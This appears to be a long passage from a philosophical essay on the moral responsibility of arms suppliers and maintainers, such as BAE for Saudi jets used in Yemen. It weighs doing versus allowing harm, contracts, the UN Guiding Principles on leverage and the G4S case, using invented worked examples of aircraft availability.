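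Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, finds that on Kutz's view the group is also accountable for whatever any participant does for its sake. If that is right, and the supplier counts as a participant, Saudi pilots would have to answer for a bribe their supplier paid to keep the maintenance work going, which can't be right. Kutz has a good answer to the mechanic who says that one repair changes nothing, but his view is poorly suited to comparing suppliers because it takes so little account of how much each one contributes.

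### Counting aircraft-days

An invented example gives an idea of the amounts. An air force has 72 aircraft, and with its supplier's support 70 percent of them are fit to fly on any given day. An aircraft-day is one aircraft fit to fly for one day, so four weeks give 72 × 0.7 × 28, or about 1,411 aircraft-days. Without support, the number of available aircraft halves every 14 days. It falls from about 50 to 25 after two weeks, and to 13 after four. The total over the four weeks is then:

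50.4 × (14 ÷ ln 2) × (1 − ¼) ≈ 763 aircraft-days

Four weeks of support therefore account for about 650 of the 1,411 aircraft-days, or 46 percent.

The figure changes a lot if another supplier steps in after two weeks, and it depends on how well the newcomer does the job.

| What happens after two weeks without support | Aircraft-days lost over four weeks |
|---|---|
| Nobody steps in | 648 |
| A new supplier stops the decline but repairs no backlog | 549 |
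| A new supplier restores availability steadily over the next two weeks | 373 |
| A new supplier restores availability at once | 197 |

The example also shows that judging repairs one at a time underestimates their combined effect. If support lapses for a single week and availability then recovers at once, the air force loses only about 55 aircraft-days. Four such weeks, each judged separately, add up to about 218, a third of what it loses when support stops for all four. Neglected faults pile up, so the fourth week without maintenance does far more damage than the first. A supplier that asks what difference each repair makes will always get a small answer and underestimate the effect of its support. It is better to judge whatever the supplier decides on at a renewal point, such as another year of support.

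We can blame suppliers according to how much they bring about even if, as some philosophers hold, one event can't be *more of a cause* than another. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute to Its Writing?*, discuss three people who each tip ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake. All of one person's liquid stays in the water, while nearly all of another's evaporates. They argue that it is enough to say the first person caused more pollution than the second. For suppliers, we can compare aircraft-days instead of pollution. Lepora and Goodin would add that the count must be a forecast, since they judge people by what they could reasonably expect when they acted.

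However, an aircraft-day doesn't always include a raid, and some raids are not wrongful. A commander with half the jets would presumably cancel training flights and patrols first. If the unlawful raids were a high priority, losing 46 percent of the aircraft-days might prevent far fewer than 46 percent of those raids.

### Did the sale already include the support?

A critic could accept all these numbers and still object that blaming the seller for the sale and again for each repair counts the same raids twice. When the company sold the jets, it expected to provide the support they would need. If its blame for the sale depends on what it could foresee at the time, that blame already covers the raids that later repairs would make possible.

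The objection does not apply to a maintenance company that never sold the jets. For a company that did both, the objection is right that the same contribution should not be counted twice. One way to avoid this is to blame the company, when judging the sale, only for what the sale made possible without any further decision by the company. Expecting to supply parts next year is different from having supplied them, because the seller can still refuse when the time comes.

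Collins and de Haan distinguish the scope of blame, which is what a supplier is to blame for, from its degree, which is how much blame it bears. A company that sold the jets and then serviced them is to blame for the bombing of the town only once. But it may be more to blame than if it had only sold them, because it had more chances to stop and knew more when it passed them up.

Knowledge gained after a sale can more than double a supplier's blame, as an example with invented numbers shows. The example leaves out shared purpose and calculates blame by multiplying responsibility and contribution, each scored from 0 to 1, by the badness of the bombing, B. The company that left made its whole contribution of 0.8 on the day of the sale, when it could foresee only a vague risk and its responsibility was 0.3. Its blame is 0.3 × 0.8 × B, or 0.24B. The company that stayed also contributed 0.8 in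 total, but only 0.3 came from the sale, when it had the same vague foresight and the same responsibility of 0.3. The other 0.5 came from later repairs, when it knew about earlier raids and its responsibility was 0.9. Its blame is 0.09B + 0.45B, or 0.54B.

Now give both companies, on the day of the sale, all the knowledge that the company that stayed would pick up later. Both end up at 0.72B and the difference disappears. In general, if the total contribution is the same, the extra blame for staying is:

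B × (contribution after the sale) × (responsibility then − responsibility at the sale)

This treats contributions as simple sums and ignores proximity and irreversibility, but it shows why knowledge gained after the sale only partly answers the objection. Such knowledge justifies extra blame only for what the supplier had not already foreseen. If responsibility rises only from 0.8 to 0.9, because the customer had a terrible record from the start, staying adds only 0.05B. This small increase does little to excuse the company, because its original sale was then nearly as bad as anything it did later.

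People also tend to learn less from new information as it accumulates. Someone who already knew of the first 232 alleged violations in Yemen probably learned less from the next 86 than from the first few. But they may have learned that another year of British advice and training had not ended the allegations, which would be important to a supplier that had justified staying by its good influence.

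Knowledge alone does not add to a supplier's complicity, either. A company that sold bombs before a war and then only reads about their use might now owe the victims something, but it has not become more complicit in the bombing, because it has made no further contribution. A repair matters morally because it is a new contribution, made with what the supplier has learned since the sale.

### One large sale against many small repairs

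Without the sale, the air force in the example would lose all 1,411 aircraft-days, compared with 650 without the support. These figures shouldn't be added together, because many aircraft-days needed both the sale and the support. A critic could conclude that the seller always contributes more than the maintainer, who only looks worse because it is involved at the time of the wrongdoing.

For some goods this is correct. The cluster bombs Britain sold to Saudi Arabia needed no British help in the years before Saudi jets dropped some of them on Yemen. Knowingly selling poison gas for use on civilians is also worse than servicing a government's jets for twenty years while suspecting an occasional unlawful raid. Lepora and Goodin's formula gives this result because the sale is irreversible, hugely harmful and made with full knowledge.

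Jets are different because they stop working without support. If availability really halved every fortnight, the whole fleet would provide only about 1,018 more aircraft-days after support ended, or about 20 days of normal flying, however long the air force waited. Support would account for roughly three-quarters of the aircraft-days in a twelve-week campaign, and a larger share in a longer war. So the case for blaming the maintainer is stronger when the equipment decays faster and the wrongdoing goes on longer, and there is hardly any case when the goods last for decades on a shelf.

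Each repair also looks small, which makes the objection tempting. The philosopher Jonathan Glover answers this with an example, summarised in Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2021). A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a hundred beans on their plate. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but together the bandits leave the village with nothing to eat. Glover concludes that each bandit has done as much harm as stealing one whole lunch.

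If 300 technicians shared the maintenance equally in the invented example, each would account for about two aircraft-days over the four weeks, which is small but not zero. The manager who signs the contract for all 300 cannot claim to have made only a small contribution.

### "Someone else would do it"

Suppliers and governments often say that if they refused, a competitor would take the business and the victims would be no better off. The Stimson Center, an American think tank that considers this argument flawed, says the Trump administration made it in 2019, after Congress voted to suspend arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Philip Hammond, the British foreign secretary who later promised spare parts to the Saudis, used the same argument after Hong Kong police fired British-made tear gas at protesters in 2014. Christensen quotes him as saying, "They could buy CS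 gas from the US."

A supplier's claim that its repair or delivery makes no difference matters if it is true. Glover, who thinks that only consequences count, accepts that an act is not wrong if it really makes no difference, even if it is taking a job in a chemical weapons lab. But he thinks that acts that seem to make no difference often have further effects that people overlook.

Many others would not go so far even if the claim were true. Christensen discusses Victor Tadros's variation on a well-known thought experiment, in which a soldier about to kill a villager offers Jim, a traveller, jellybeans to do it instead. The villager dies either way, but it still seems wrong for Jim to kill. Christensen notes that most arms exporters differ from Jim because they only foresee harm, while Jim has to intend it. But he sketches another reason to condemn them. The victims are badly off partly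 because so many suppliers are willing to arm their oppressor, and a seller who uses this as an excuse is turning their misfortune into an opportunity for profit.

In Lepora and Goodin's terms, a willing competitor lowers a supplier's centrality, but not to zero. Their example is a back-up assassin, whose shot is "potentially essential" because the first assassin's gun might jam. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, agrees that people can contribute to an outcome that would have happened without them, as each of ten thousand stone-throwers does when ten stones would have been enough to kill. But Katz concedes that if the contribution is tiny, the reason to avoid it may also be weak, and that calling it complicity doesn't make that reason stronger. That seems right, and it suggests that an individual mechanic whose colleague can take over the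 same shift may have only a weak reason to refuse the work.

The firm is usually in a different position, because its replacement would need time to obtain the technical data, a supply of parts and technicians who know the aircraft. Even in the invented case where a new supplier arrives after two weeks and repairs everything overnight, the air force loses 197 aircraft-days. In a more believable case it loses 373. The strength of the argument that "someone else would do it" therefore depends on how fast real customers have found new suppliers after a cut-off. A bomb maker with ten competitors may make no difference by refusing an order, if the air force can rely on its stocks until the next delivery. But a maintenance company that leaves in the middle of a campaign nearly always makes some difference for a while, though whether leaving would count as doing harm is a separate question.

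Christensen also asks what a supplier must know before it can rely on the argument. He imagines an official who approves a sale without looking at evidence that would have shown the sale made no difference. The official still seems to act wrongly. Customers buy weapons to affect other people, and they choose a particular supplier because it is cheaper or better, so the natural presumption is that the supply does make a difference. A maintenance company that has never worked out who would replace it, or how long that would take, has not rebutted this presumption, even if a competitor turns out to be ready to take over.

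## When a supplier withdraws, does it do harm or stop helping?

A supplier under pressure to withdraw can answer that withdrawing would hurt people too. If BAE stopped servicing Saudi jets, fewer of them could defend Saudi cities against Houthi drones and missiles, and civilians there might die. Many people would still think it worse for BAE to help bomb Yemeni villages than to stop helping to protect Saudi cities. Philosophers disagree about whether this moral difference is real and, if it is, what it consists of.

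### Doing harm and allowing it

Woollard (2012), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, introduces the difference with a mountain rescue. A rescuer is driving two badly injured men to hospital when she sees a third man, Charlie, trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If she stops to free him, the other two will die, so it seems that she may drive on. In a second case, the boulder is blocking the road and she can only get through by pushing it towards Charlie. Again two men would live and one would die, but this time it seems wrong for her to continue. According to the *doctrine of doing and allowing*, that is because doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it.

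The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts two cases with which James Rachels tried to refute the doctrine. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems just as bad as Smith. Warren Quinn answered that the doctrine concerns how strong a reason someone needs, and that killing and letting die can be equally bad when neither is justified. So a company that abandons civilians for no good reason can't excuse itself by saying it only allowed them to die.

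Philippa Foot, who began the modern debate in 1967, distinguished doing harm from allowing it by a person's role in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. On her account, people do harm if they start the sequence or sustain it when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm if they fail to interrupt it, or if they remove an obstacle that would have stopped it.

The last part of this account has a problem. Suppose someone jumps from a burning building towards a safety net, and an enemy pulls the net away. The enemy has only removed an obstacle to the person's death, but it would be absurd to say that he merely allowed it.

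### McMahan's test for withdrawn aid

In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan (1993) asks why some people who withdraw protection kill and others only let die. On his test, they merely allow the harm if they provided the protection themselves and it either still needs something more from them or has not yet begun to work. Otherwise they do harm. For example, an enemy who removes a firefighter's net from under a falling person does harm, because he did not provide the net.

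Two cases from McMahan's later book, *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), show how it works. In the first, a swimmer tries to haul a drowning man to shore. The man panics and claws at him, so the swimmer has to push him off and swim away to save himself. The push is a vigorous action, and the man drowns because of it. Yet the swimmer has only stopped saving him, and the man is back where he would have been if nobody had tried to help.

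In the second case, an earthquake cracks a pipe at a factory, and a worker seals it before any poison escapes. Years later he removes the seal, and the poison kills someone. He provided this protection too, but it had long required no further work from him. The people nearby were safe until he removed the seal, so he killed the victim.

McMahan adds that help can still be "in progress" when the helper has nothing left to do, as long as it uses the helper's own resources, such as their body, money or machines. He makes an exception for people who created the danger. If they hold it off for a while and then stop, the act that created it becomes a killing.

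### Applying the test to bombs and jets

In both cases the helper protects the victim, so the drowning man is worse off when the swimmer lets go. An arms supplier helps the air force, and the victims are the people the air force bombs. They are safer when the maintenance company leaves, so from their point of view the company needs to justify staying rather than leaving.

McMahan's verdicts therefore don't carry over directly, but we can still ask, as he does, whether the help now works by itself or needs more from whoever provides it. A delivered bomb is like the sealed pipe because it will work without anything further from the seller, so a seller that does nothing about it afterwards is only failing to undo an earlier act. A jet that needs work every month is more like the drowning man, who stays afloat only as long as somebody holds him up. The company that maintains the jet is still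 acting, and in Foot's terms it helps to sustain a bombing campaign that would otherwise run down.

Reversing another of Quinn's examples, which Woollard discusses, makes this clearer. In the original, a man who regularly refuels his aged neighbour's furnace rushes off one day to save some friends instead. The neighbour freezes, but the man has only allowed it. If the furnace were instead pumping poisonous fumes into the house next door, someone who had delivered a month's fuel and left would no longer be doing anything, though he might have a duty to come back, whereas someone who shovelled in coal every evening would be keeping the fumes coming. He could stop just by staying at home.

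Unlike a furnace, though, a pilot makes decisions, so it would go too far to say that the mechanics themselves bomb the village. They actively contribute to harm that other people do, which is less serious than dropping the bombs but is more than merely allowing the harm.

The distinction also can't show which supplier has the worse record. The company that left behind ten years of parts and trained crews acted too, when it handed them over. But once the war has begun, that company would have to do something new to reduce the harm, while the company that stayed could reduce it by ending its support.

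McMahan's test applies without change to people whom the support protects. BAE did not launch the missiles aimed at Saudi cities, and any protection its maintenance gives depends on BAE continuing the work. If BAE left, it would, like the swimmer, be allowing harm to the people in those cities. A supplier that used a remote lock to switch off an air-defence radar it had sold would be more like the worker who unsealed the pipe.

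### Does it matter who owns the machine?

In *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, Persson and Savulescu (2005) object that McMahan's test already depends on moral judgements, because resources that "properly belong" to someone are those the person may rightfully use. They suspect that he classifies some withdrawals as letting die because he already thinks them permissible. If so, it would be circular to say that they are permissible because they are only cases of letting die.

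They also argue that McMahan's account has odd implications. If a man takes fish he bred himself out of the aquarium he owns, the account implies that he lets them die. If a fish from the sea had slipped in among them, it implies that he would kill that fish and let the rest die.

Persson and Savulescu propose a test that ignores ownership. You let something happen if it will happen unless you make a change, and you know you could make one but decide not to. You cause it if it happens because of a change you make. By this test, switching off a life-support machine causes a death, whoever owns the machine, though Persson and Savulescu think it may still be right.

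The table shows how the two tests classify three ways of withdrawing support that protects innocent people.

| What the supplier does | McMahan | Persson and Savulescu |
|---|---|---|
| Sends no more parts for an air-defence radar | Allows the harm | Lets it happen |
| Switches off servers that it owns and rents out | Allows the harm | Causes it |
| Remotely disables a radar that it has sold | Does harm | Causes it |

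The criticism matters little for jets. Persson and Savulescu agree that not hanging up another bag of food when a patient's last one runs out would be letting the patient die, and not sending the next spare part is much the same. They would also have to agree that fitting the part makes a change, so a company that keeps repairing jets is doing something on either test.

Rented servers are a harder case. If they ran unattended, then on Persson and Savulescu's test a provider that left them on would merely be *letting* its customer use them, and the comparison with aircraft maintenance would fail. Real data centres need power, cooling, repairs and security, so a cloud provider is nearly always acting as well. But the argument then depends much more on the work its staff do than on its ownership of the machines.

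There is also a case for openly letting ownership help decide whether someone does harm or merely allows it. Woollard imagines a man who can save his wife from a burning building only by moving a safety net that is already in place to catch a stranger at another. If he owns the net, moving it seems permissible and merely allows the stranger's death, but if the stranger owns it, he does harm by moving it. His motive is the same in both cases, so malice can't explain the difference. This is a reasonable defence of McMahan, but anyone who accepts it has to settle who is entitled to what before deciding who did harm, and a supplier and its customer may disagree about those entitlements.

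Persson and Savulescu go further and deny that the distinction matters morally at all. Suppose a dying patient depends on a drug, and the shock of suddenly losing it would kill him. His doctors learn that he will soon fall into a final coma with or without the drug. If stopping the drug would kill him at the moment the coma would have begun, stopping it makes no difference to him, and forbidding it seems unreasonable. So killing isn't always harder to justify than letting die.

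That may be right about this patient, who loses nothing, but the distinction could still matter in other cases. Frances Kamm, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, argues that a factor can count in one context and not in another. McMahan concedes in his 1993 abstract that the intuitions behind the distinction may be less well grounded than one would wish. If the distinction is worthless, BAE would have to count a Saudi death that it allowed by leaving as equal to a Yemeni death that it helped to cause by staying. It might still have to leave, but only if staying would lead to more deaths.

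### What a one-off seller still owes

A company that sold bombs and left does not escape responsibility just because it is no longer acting. Philosophers discuss a similar case in which a woman put poison in a teapot this morning, and her victim will drink from it this afternoon unless she warns him. If she says nothing, she doesn't poison him a second time, but she allows her earlier act to kill him.

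Jason Hanna's two variations on this case suggest that her duty is stronger than a bystander's but doesn't permit her to do fresh harm. If she can either warn her victim or save five strangers from drowning, it seems she must warn her victim, though normally she should save the five. But she may not drive over an unconscious man in the road, even if she can't otherwise get there to save five people from her own poison. Unruh (2021), in *Letting Climate Change*, treats such cases as an unusual kind of allowing, in which a person's own part in creating the danger carries extra weight. Unruh thinks they resemble climate change, where the harm also comes long after the act.

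The same reasoning applies to bombs in a warehouse. Their seller should warn people who can act on the warning, offer to take the bombs back, and give bomb-disposal teams the technical details they need. If the bombs have already killed people, the seller may also owe money to the survivors. Britain offered to take back the cluster bombs it had sold to Saudi Arabia. After the Saudis refused, Britain could still have published a warning, but it would have been wrong to bomb the depot if people lived next door.

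The seller's duty is presumably weaker than the poisoner's, because the poisoner meant to kill and nobody else's decision stood between her act and the death. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland argue that people who enable harm, for instance by removing a rock that would have stopped a runaway cart, must give up more to protect the victims than people who merely allow it, but less than people who do it. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, agrees that enabling is a useful idea, but doubts that every removal of a barrier counts as enabling. It seems right that a seller owes the victims more than a stranger does and less than the pilot does, although selling a weapon is not quite the same as removing a rock.

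Ingmar Persson finds it a little self-indulgent to care more about one's own violations than about everyone else's. A seller might be able to save ten people by recalling its bombs, or twenty by spending the same money on an ambulance service. One reason to recall the bombs anyway is that the people they threaten have a complaint against this seller in particular, and the people who need ambulances do not. That reason weakens as the gap in lives saved widens, and a seller whose recall is hopeless would do better to spend the money on the victims.

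In one respect, the seller that left is worse off than the maintainer, because it may have to spend a great deal on a recall that the customer can refuse.

### Does a promise to help with a wrong still bind?

Suppliers that want to stay can point to their contracts. In 1986 Britain promised that its staff would support the arming of Saudi aircraft during a war, whether or not the war was lawful. On a common view, a promise like this does not bind once keeping it would mean helping with a wrong, because the duty not to help came first. But Owens (2016) argues in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations* that even "wicked promises" can bind, so a person may have one obligation to keep such a promise and another not to.

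A promise of support can be a real obligation and still lose to a stronger one, so it doesn't settle whether a supplier should withdraw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a promise creates a duty only to the person who received it, while we owe the duty not to harm to everyone. The Saudi government could therefore have released Britain from its promise, but not from its duty to Yemeni villagers. It would be strange if two governments could reduce what they owe to a third group by signing an agreement with each other.

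Owens's view matters more for what happens after the supplier withdraws. A supplier that breaks a binding promise may owe its customer an explanation, a refund or help finding a replacement. If the promise was never binding, the supplier may owe nothing. Either way, a customer that used the service to commit atrocities has little ground for complaint, because its own conduct created the conflict.

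A contract is a better excuse for continuing support if the company signed it before anyone could foresee the wrong, because the company is then not at fault for having to choose between breaking the contract and contributing to the wrong. BAE agreed a new Typhoon support contract in 2018, after three years of bombing and hundreds of alleged violations. If keeping that contract meant contributing to unlawful raids, BAE had knowingly put itself in that position and could fairly be expected to pay the penalties for leaving.

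But few support contracts are simply promises to help with a wrong. BAE promised to keep jets in working order, and the same jet may fly both lawful patrols and unlawful raids. The promise keeps some force if unlawful raids are rare and accidental, but very little if the customer has made them a regular part of how it fights.

### People who come to depend on the support

A supplier that stops helping doesn't do harm merely because the customer has arranged its whole operation around that help, just as the man who failed to refuel the furnace did not kill his neighbour. But the earlier version of McMahan's test, which Persson and Savulescu quote, applies only if the helper is "not causally responsible" for the need. If a cloud provider persuaded a hospital to scrap its own servers and then cut it off, the provider helped to create the need, so it can't claim that it merely stopped helping.

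BAE may have some responsibility of this kind towards the Saudi air force, because BAE's staff often found it easier to do the work themselves than to train Saudis to do it. That could give the air force a claim to more training or a proper handover, but not to BAE's help with unlawful bombing.

Innocent third parties have a much better claim than the customer. If the doctrine of doing and allowing is right, a supplier needs a stronger justification for contributing to the deaths of Yemeni civilians than for ceasing to protect Saudi ones. This favours leaving when similar numbers of people would die either way. But a supplier might still be right to stay if its work protected thousands of people and only occasionally contributed to an unlawful raid.

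It also matters whether someone other than the Saudi air force could protect Saudi cities. If the RAF patrols that Britain has promised over Saudi Arabia can do this, Britain can help defend the cities without repairing jets that bomb Yemen. The need for air defence is then only a weak reason to keep the maintenance contract.

Suppose a company rents servers from a cloud provider and uses them both to run an ambulance dispatch system and to help a government hunt down dissidents. The provider may have good reason to cut the company off, but callers who need an ambulance have done nothing wrong. The provider should at least give the ambulance service time to move and let it take its records. Woollard thinks that if your car is shielding a man from a boulder, driving it away only allows the boulder to hit him, whereas driving away his own car does him harm. By the same reasoning, a provider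 that takes back its own servers may only be allowing harm, but one that deletes the ambulance service's records is doing harm.

How much notice a supplier owes therefore depends on who needs it. The ambulance service should get as long as it reasonably needs to find another provider. The customer is not owed notice for the wrongful part of its work, because a notice period means more support for that work. The invented air force loses half its available jets every two weeks without maintenance, so four weeks' notice with full support would more than double the flying it could still do, compared with an immediate stop. The supplier should still tell the crews immediately which jets are unsafe to fly.

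## Does the power to stop create a duty to use it?

A supplier with the power to stop may do more good by staying and making demands. An air force that depends on a maintenance company has a reason to listen when the company objects to how it bombs. *Leverage* is the ability to change another party's conduct, whether by ending supply, threatening to end it or setting conditions. A supplier with the power to stop still has very little leverage if its customer would rather lose the support than change.

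The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are the main international standard for what companies should do with their leverage. John Ruggie drafted them as the UN's special representative on the subject, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. They are not law, and it is largely up to national courts to decide whether a company that ignores them is legally liable.

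### Causing, contributing and being linked

What a company should do depends on how it is involved in a harm. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, explained the three kinds of involvement in 2017 with examples from banking.

| Involvement | Example | What the company should do | Should it help to provide a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | A bank discriminates against women when hiring | Stop or prevent the harm | Yes |
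| Contributing | A bank finances a project that clearly risks driving people from their homes, and never presses its client to reduce the risk | Stop or prevent its contribution, and use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm | Yes |
| Directly linked | A bank is one of several lenders to a client that breaks agreed safety rules and endangers workers | Use its leverage to reduce the harm | Not required, though it may |

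Principle 19 and its commentary set out steps for a company that is only linked to a harm. The company should use any leverage it has. If it has too little, it should look for more, for example by offering the customer training or joining forces with other companies. If it cannot get more, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account credible assessments of the harm that ending it would do to people's rights. BAE, for instance, would have to consider the Saudi civilians whom its maintenance helps to protect.

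Leaving is harder if the relationship is "crucial" to the company. The commentary's example is one that provides something essential to the business that the company can't reasonably get elsewhere. This fits a buyer who depends on a supplier better than a supplier who depends on a big customer's money, so BAE could not easily use it to defend its Saudi contracts. Even in a crucial relationship, the more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change. A company that stays should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and must accept any damage to its reputation, finances or legal position.

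A company that contributes to a harm should stop contributing without working through these steps first, and use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains. Its duty therefore depends largely on whether servicing a jet contributes to unlawful raids or is only linked to them. OHCHR does not count help as contributing if it has only a trivial effect on the client, but maintenance that accounts for nearly half of an air force's flying, as in the invented example of the 72 aircraft, is not trivial. OHCHR also argues that a loan does not by itself facilitate abuse, because the abuse depends on what the client decides. An air force makes its own decisions too, but most loans have nothing to do with violence, whereas ground-attack jets are built to drop bombs. A company that keeps them flying through a campaign with hundreds of alleged violations seems to be more than just linked to any unlawful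 raids.

### When a link becomes a contribution

OHCHR gave its 2017 advice in response to questions from BankTrack, which campaigns about bank lending. Earlier that year, an informal group of banks had declared in a paper that banks would not generally cause or contribute to harms from their clients' operations. According to BankTrack, Ruggie said publicly that he was "deeply troubled" by the paper.

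OHCHR disagreed with the banks, and added that a bank's position can get worse over time. A bank that learns its loan is directly linked to a client's continuing abuse could raise the matter with the client's board, persuade other banks to press the client too, or make further finance conditional on improvement. If it takes no reasonable steps of this kind, OHCHR wrote, it "could eventually be seen to be facilitating" the abuse, and would then be contributing to it.

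This is probably the clearest official statement that a company's responsibility can grow during a relationship. The bank's responsibility grows only if it learns of the abuse and then does too little about it, not simply because time passes. A one-off seller may also learn of abuse, but it has fewer reasonable steps left to take because it has no next delivery on which to set conditions. Failing to act therefore counts more heavily against a supplier that is still making deliveries.

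OHCHR also holds that if a bank knows of a risk and takes reasonable steps to prevent it, the bank is "in principle" only linked to the harm, rather than contributing to it, even if the harm still happens. Otherwise banks would answer for everything their clients did, however hard they had tried to prevent it. That is fair to a bank that has already lent the money, but it suits a maintenance company less well. If a company repairs a jet and sends a letter of protest with the bill, the letter does not change what the repair allows the jet to do. If protesting were enough to turn a supplier's contribution into a mere link, the supplier could go on repairing jets for years without being treated as a contributor to the harm.

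Neither OHCHR nor Principle 19 gives a deadline for persuasion. An example with invented numbers shows why some patience can be justified, and why it should run out. An air force carries out ten unlawful raids a month in a war that will last another year. Without its maintenance company it would manage only seven, so if the company leaves today it prevents 36 raids. Suppose the company instead spends three months pressing the air force to choose its targets more carefully. If this works, the raids fall to two a month for the remaining nine months, which prevents 72. If it fails and the company then leaves, it prevents 27. With *p* as the chance of success, pressing first prevents more raids if:

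72*p* + 27(1 − *p*) > 36

So the company needs a better than 20 percent chance of success. After one failure, another three months of pressing is worthwhile only if the chance is above 30 percent, and after two failures it has to be above 60 percent. Each failure is also evidence that the chance is lower than the company thought. In a longer war the company could reasonably be more patient, because success would have more time to do good. But the calculation counts all raids equally, including those the company helps make possible while it is still negotiating. If contributing to harm is harder to justify than allowing it, the company needs a higher chance of success than these thresholds.

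### G4S at Israeli checkpoints and prisons

The OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, has its own guidelines for multinational companies, which since 2011 have included a duty to address harms that a company is only linked to. Every government that adheres to them must maintain a National Contact Point to consider complaints. In November 2013 a British charity, Lawyers for Palestinian Human Rights, complained to the UK's contact point about G4S, a UK-based security company.

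The UK National Contact Point's *Lawyers for Palestinian Human Rights (LPHR) & G4S PLC* (2015) is especially relevant because much of G4S's work was maintenance. The company serviced baggage scanners and metal detectors at Israeli checkpoints, including some along the barrier between Israel and the West Bank. It also installed and maintained cameras, access controls and public address systems in Israeli prisons. G4S pointed out that it did not own the scanners, and that its staff did not operate the prison equipment or deal with prisoners.

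Reviewers hired by G4S appeared to conclude that the company had no obligations regarding abuses at these sites because its staff did not operate the equipment. The contact point called this interpretation "too narrow". It saw no evidence that G4S's staff or equipment had played a direct part in the abuses, but found that G4S still had to try to address them and had not shown that it was doing so. If the contact point is right, a maintenance company still has a duty to use its leverage, despite the similar argument that BAE's chairman made about Yemen.

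G4S signed the contracts between 2004 and 2010, and the contact point found nothing wrong with that under the guidelines of the time. But once the new duty took effect in September 2011, G4S had to address abuses it already knew about under its existing contracts. So a supplier can be at fault for how it behaves during a contract even if it did nothing wrong by signing it.

G4S seemed to have some leverage. It had 8,000 staff and 50,000 customers in Israel, and had successfully lobbied the government there about employment law and public tendering. The contact point suggested that G4S could lobby about the abuses too, share good practice, or adopt new practices for future contracts, but recognised that long contracts and state security rules might limit what the company could achieve. The contact point regarded withdrawal as a last resort and did not recommend it. It thought G4S had concentrated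 too much on whether keeping the contracts was justified.

G4S welcomed the outcome and quoted the contact point's statement that it had found no "general failure" to respect human rights. In *LPHR statement responding to G4S' public statement on NCP findings* (2015), the charity objected that G4S did not mention the three obligations it had breached. G4S's quotation was accurate but selective. The charity's count of three, however, makes the finding sound worse than it was. The contact point found one specific failure and called the other two breaches "technical" because they followed automatically from the first.

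The charity went further than the contact point, arguing in *LPHR Commentary on the UK National Contact Point Final Statement* that G4S could only respect Palestinians' rights by ending its relationship with the Israeli agencies immediately. At its 2014 annual meeting, G4S announced that it would let its prison contracts expire over the next three years and not renew them, as DanWatch, a Danish investigative group, reported in *G4S pulls out of Israeli Prisons*. Some of the prison contracts also required G4S to service each piece of equipment for a set period after providing it, so its maintenance duties could outlast the contracts.

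The case is a limited precedent because the contact point could not compel anyone to give evidence and did not decide whether maintaining the equipment amounted to contributing to the abuses. If it had found that maintenance did, G4S might have had to stop the work rather than try to persuade its customers.

### What arms companies owe after delivery

*Responsible business conduct in the arms sector* (2022), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, applies the Guiding Principles to weapons. It includes maintenance, repair and overhaul in the arms sector, along with software and cloud services that customers may use with weapons.

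Arms companies often argue that a government export licence settles whether they should supply a customer, and BAE gave a similar answer about Yemen. The Working Group rejects this argument. It wants companies to investigate the risks to human rights in every case, even when the government has granted a licence, and to look harder during armed conflicts. It found that most do not, and that few examine the harm their products may do in particular conflicts. Companies that have contributed to abuses should help provide a remedy, including compensation.

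Under the Guiding Principles, a company should reassess the risks before major decisions, when conditions change, and periodically throughout a relationship. A company that services jets should therefore reassess them when a war breaks out or its contract comes up for renewal. For continuing suppliers, this is close to a duty to track weapons after delivery, which the Working Group's recommendations do not include as a separate duty. It is less clear what the Guiding Principles require of a company that delivered bombs ten years ago and no longer deals with the customer.

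### Is power enough to create responsibility?

In the cases so far, the company's own goods or services have some connection with the harm. Ruggie (2008), in *Clarifying the Concepts of "Sphere of influence" and "Complicity"*, argued that influence without such a connection is not enough to make a company responsible. Companies can influence many organisations whose abuses they have nothing to do with, and holding them responsible for all those abuses would assume that "can implies ought". Ruggie also thought such a rule would invite manipulation, because a government could neglect its own duties in the hope that public pressure would make a company take them over.

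Wood (2012), in *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility*, agrees that power alone is not enough to create a responsibility. A prosperous Canadian company with no ties to Cambodia does not have to help Cambodian children just because it could. But Wood thinks leverage can help to create a responsibility, even for a company that contributed nothing to the harm. He starts from the duty to rescue. A bystander may have to save a drowning baby, but only if they can swim, so the ability to help is part of what creates the duty.

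A complete stranger has this duty only in emergencies, and only if helping costs little. Wood argues that an existing relationship justifies asking for more, in less urgent cases. He sets four conditions for a duty to use leverage:

- The company has a morally significant connection to the abuser or the victims, which can come from a relationship with them or from its own products and activities.
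- It can make an appreciable difference, alone or with others.
- The cost to the company is acceptable.
- The threat to human rights is substantial.

The duty gets stronger as the connection, the threat and the company's ability to help increase, and weaker as the cost rises. The duty is to make a reasonable effort, so a company that does so and fails has still met it.

Wood also points out that the Guiding Principles, which Ruggie drafted later, partly support this view. Under them, a company that is only linked to a harm has by definition not contributed to it, but should still use its leverage. Wood infers that the company's responsibility must come from its ability to influence others. Ruggie could reply that the responsibility comes from the link, and that leverage only determines what the company can do about the harm.

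Ruggie and Wood would disagree more clearly about abuses unrelated to a company's work. Suppose the Saudi government jailed a peaceful critic who had nothing to do with aircraft. Ruggie would not think BAE had a responsibility to help just because it had influence in Riyadh, but Wood might think its close relationship with the government gave it one, if it could help without much sacrifice.

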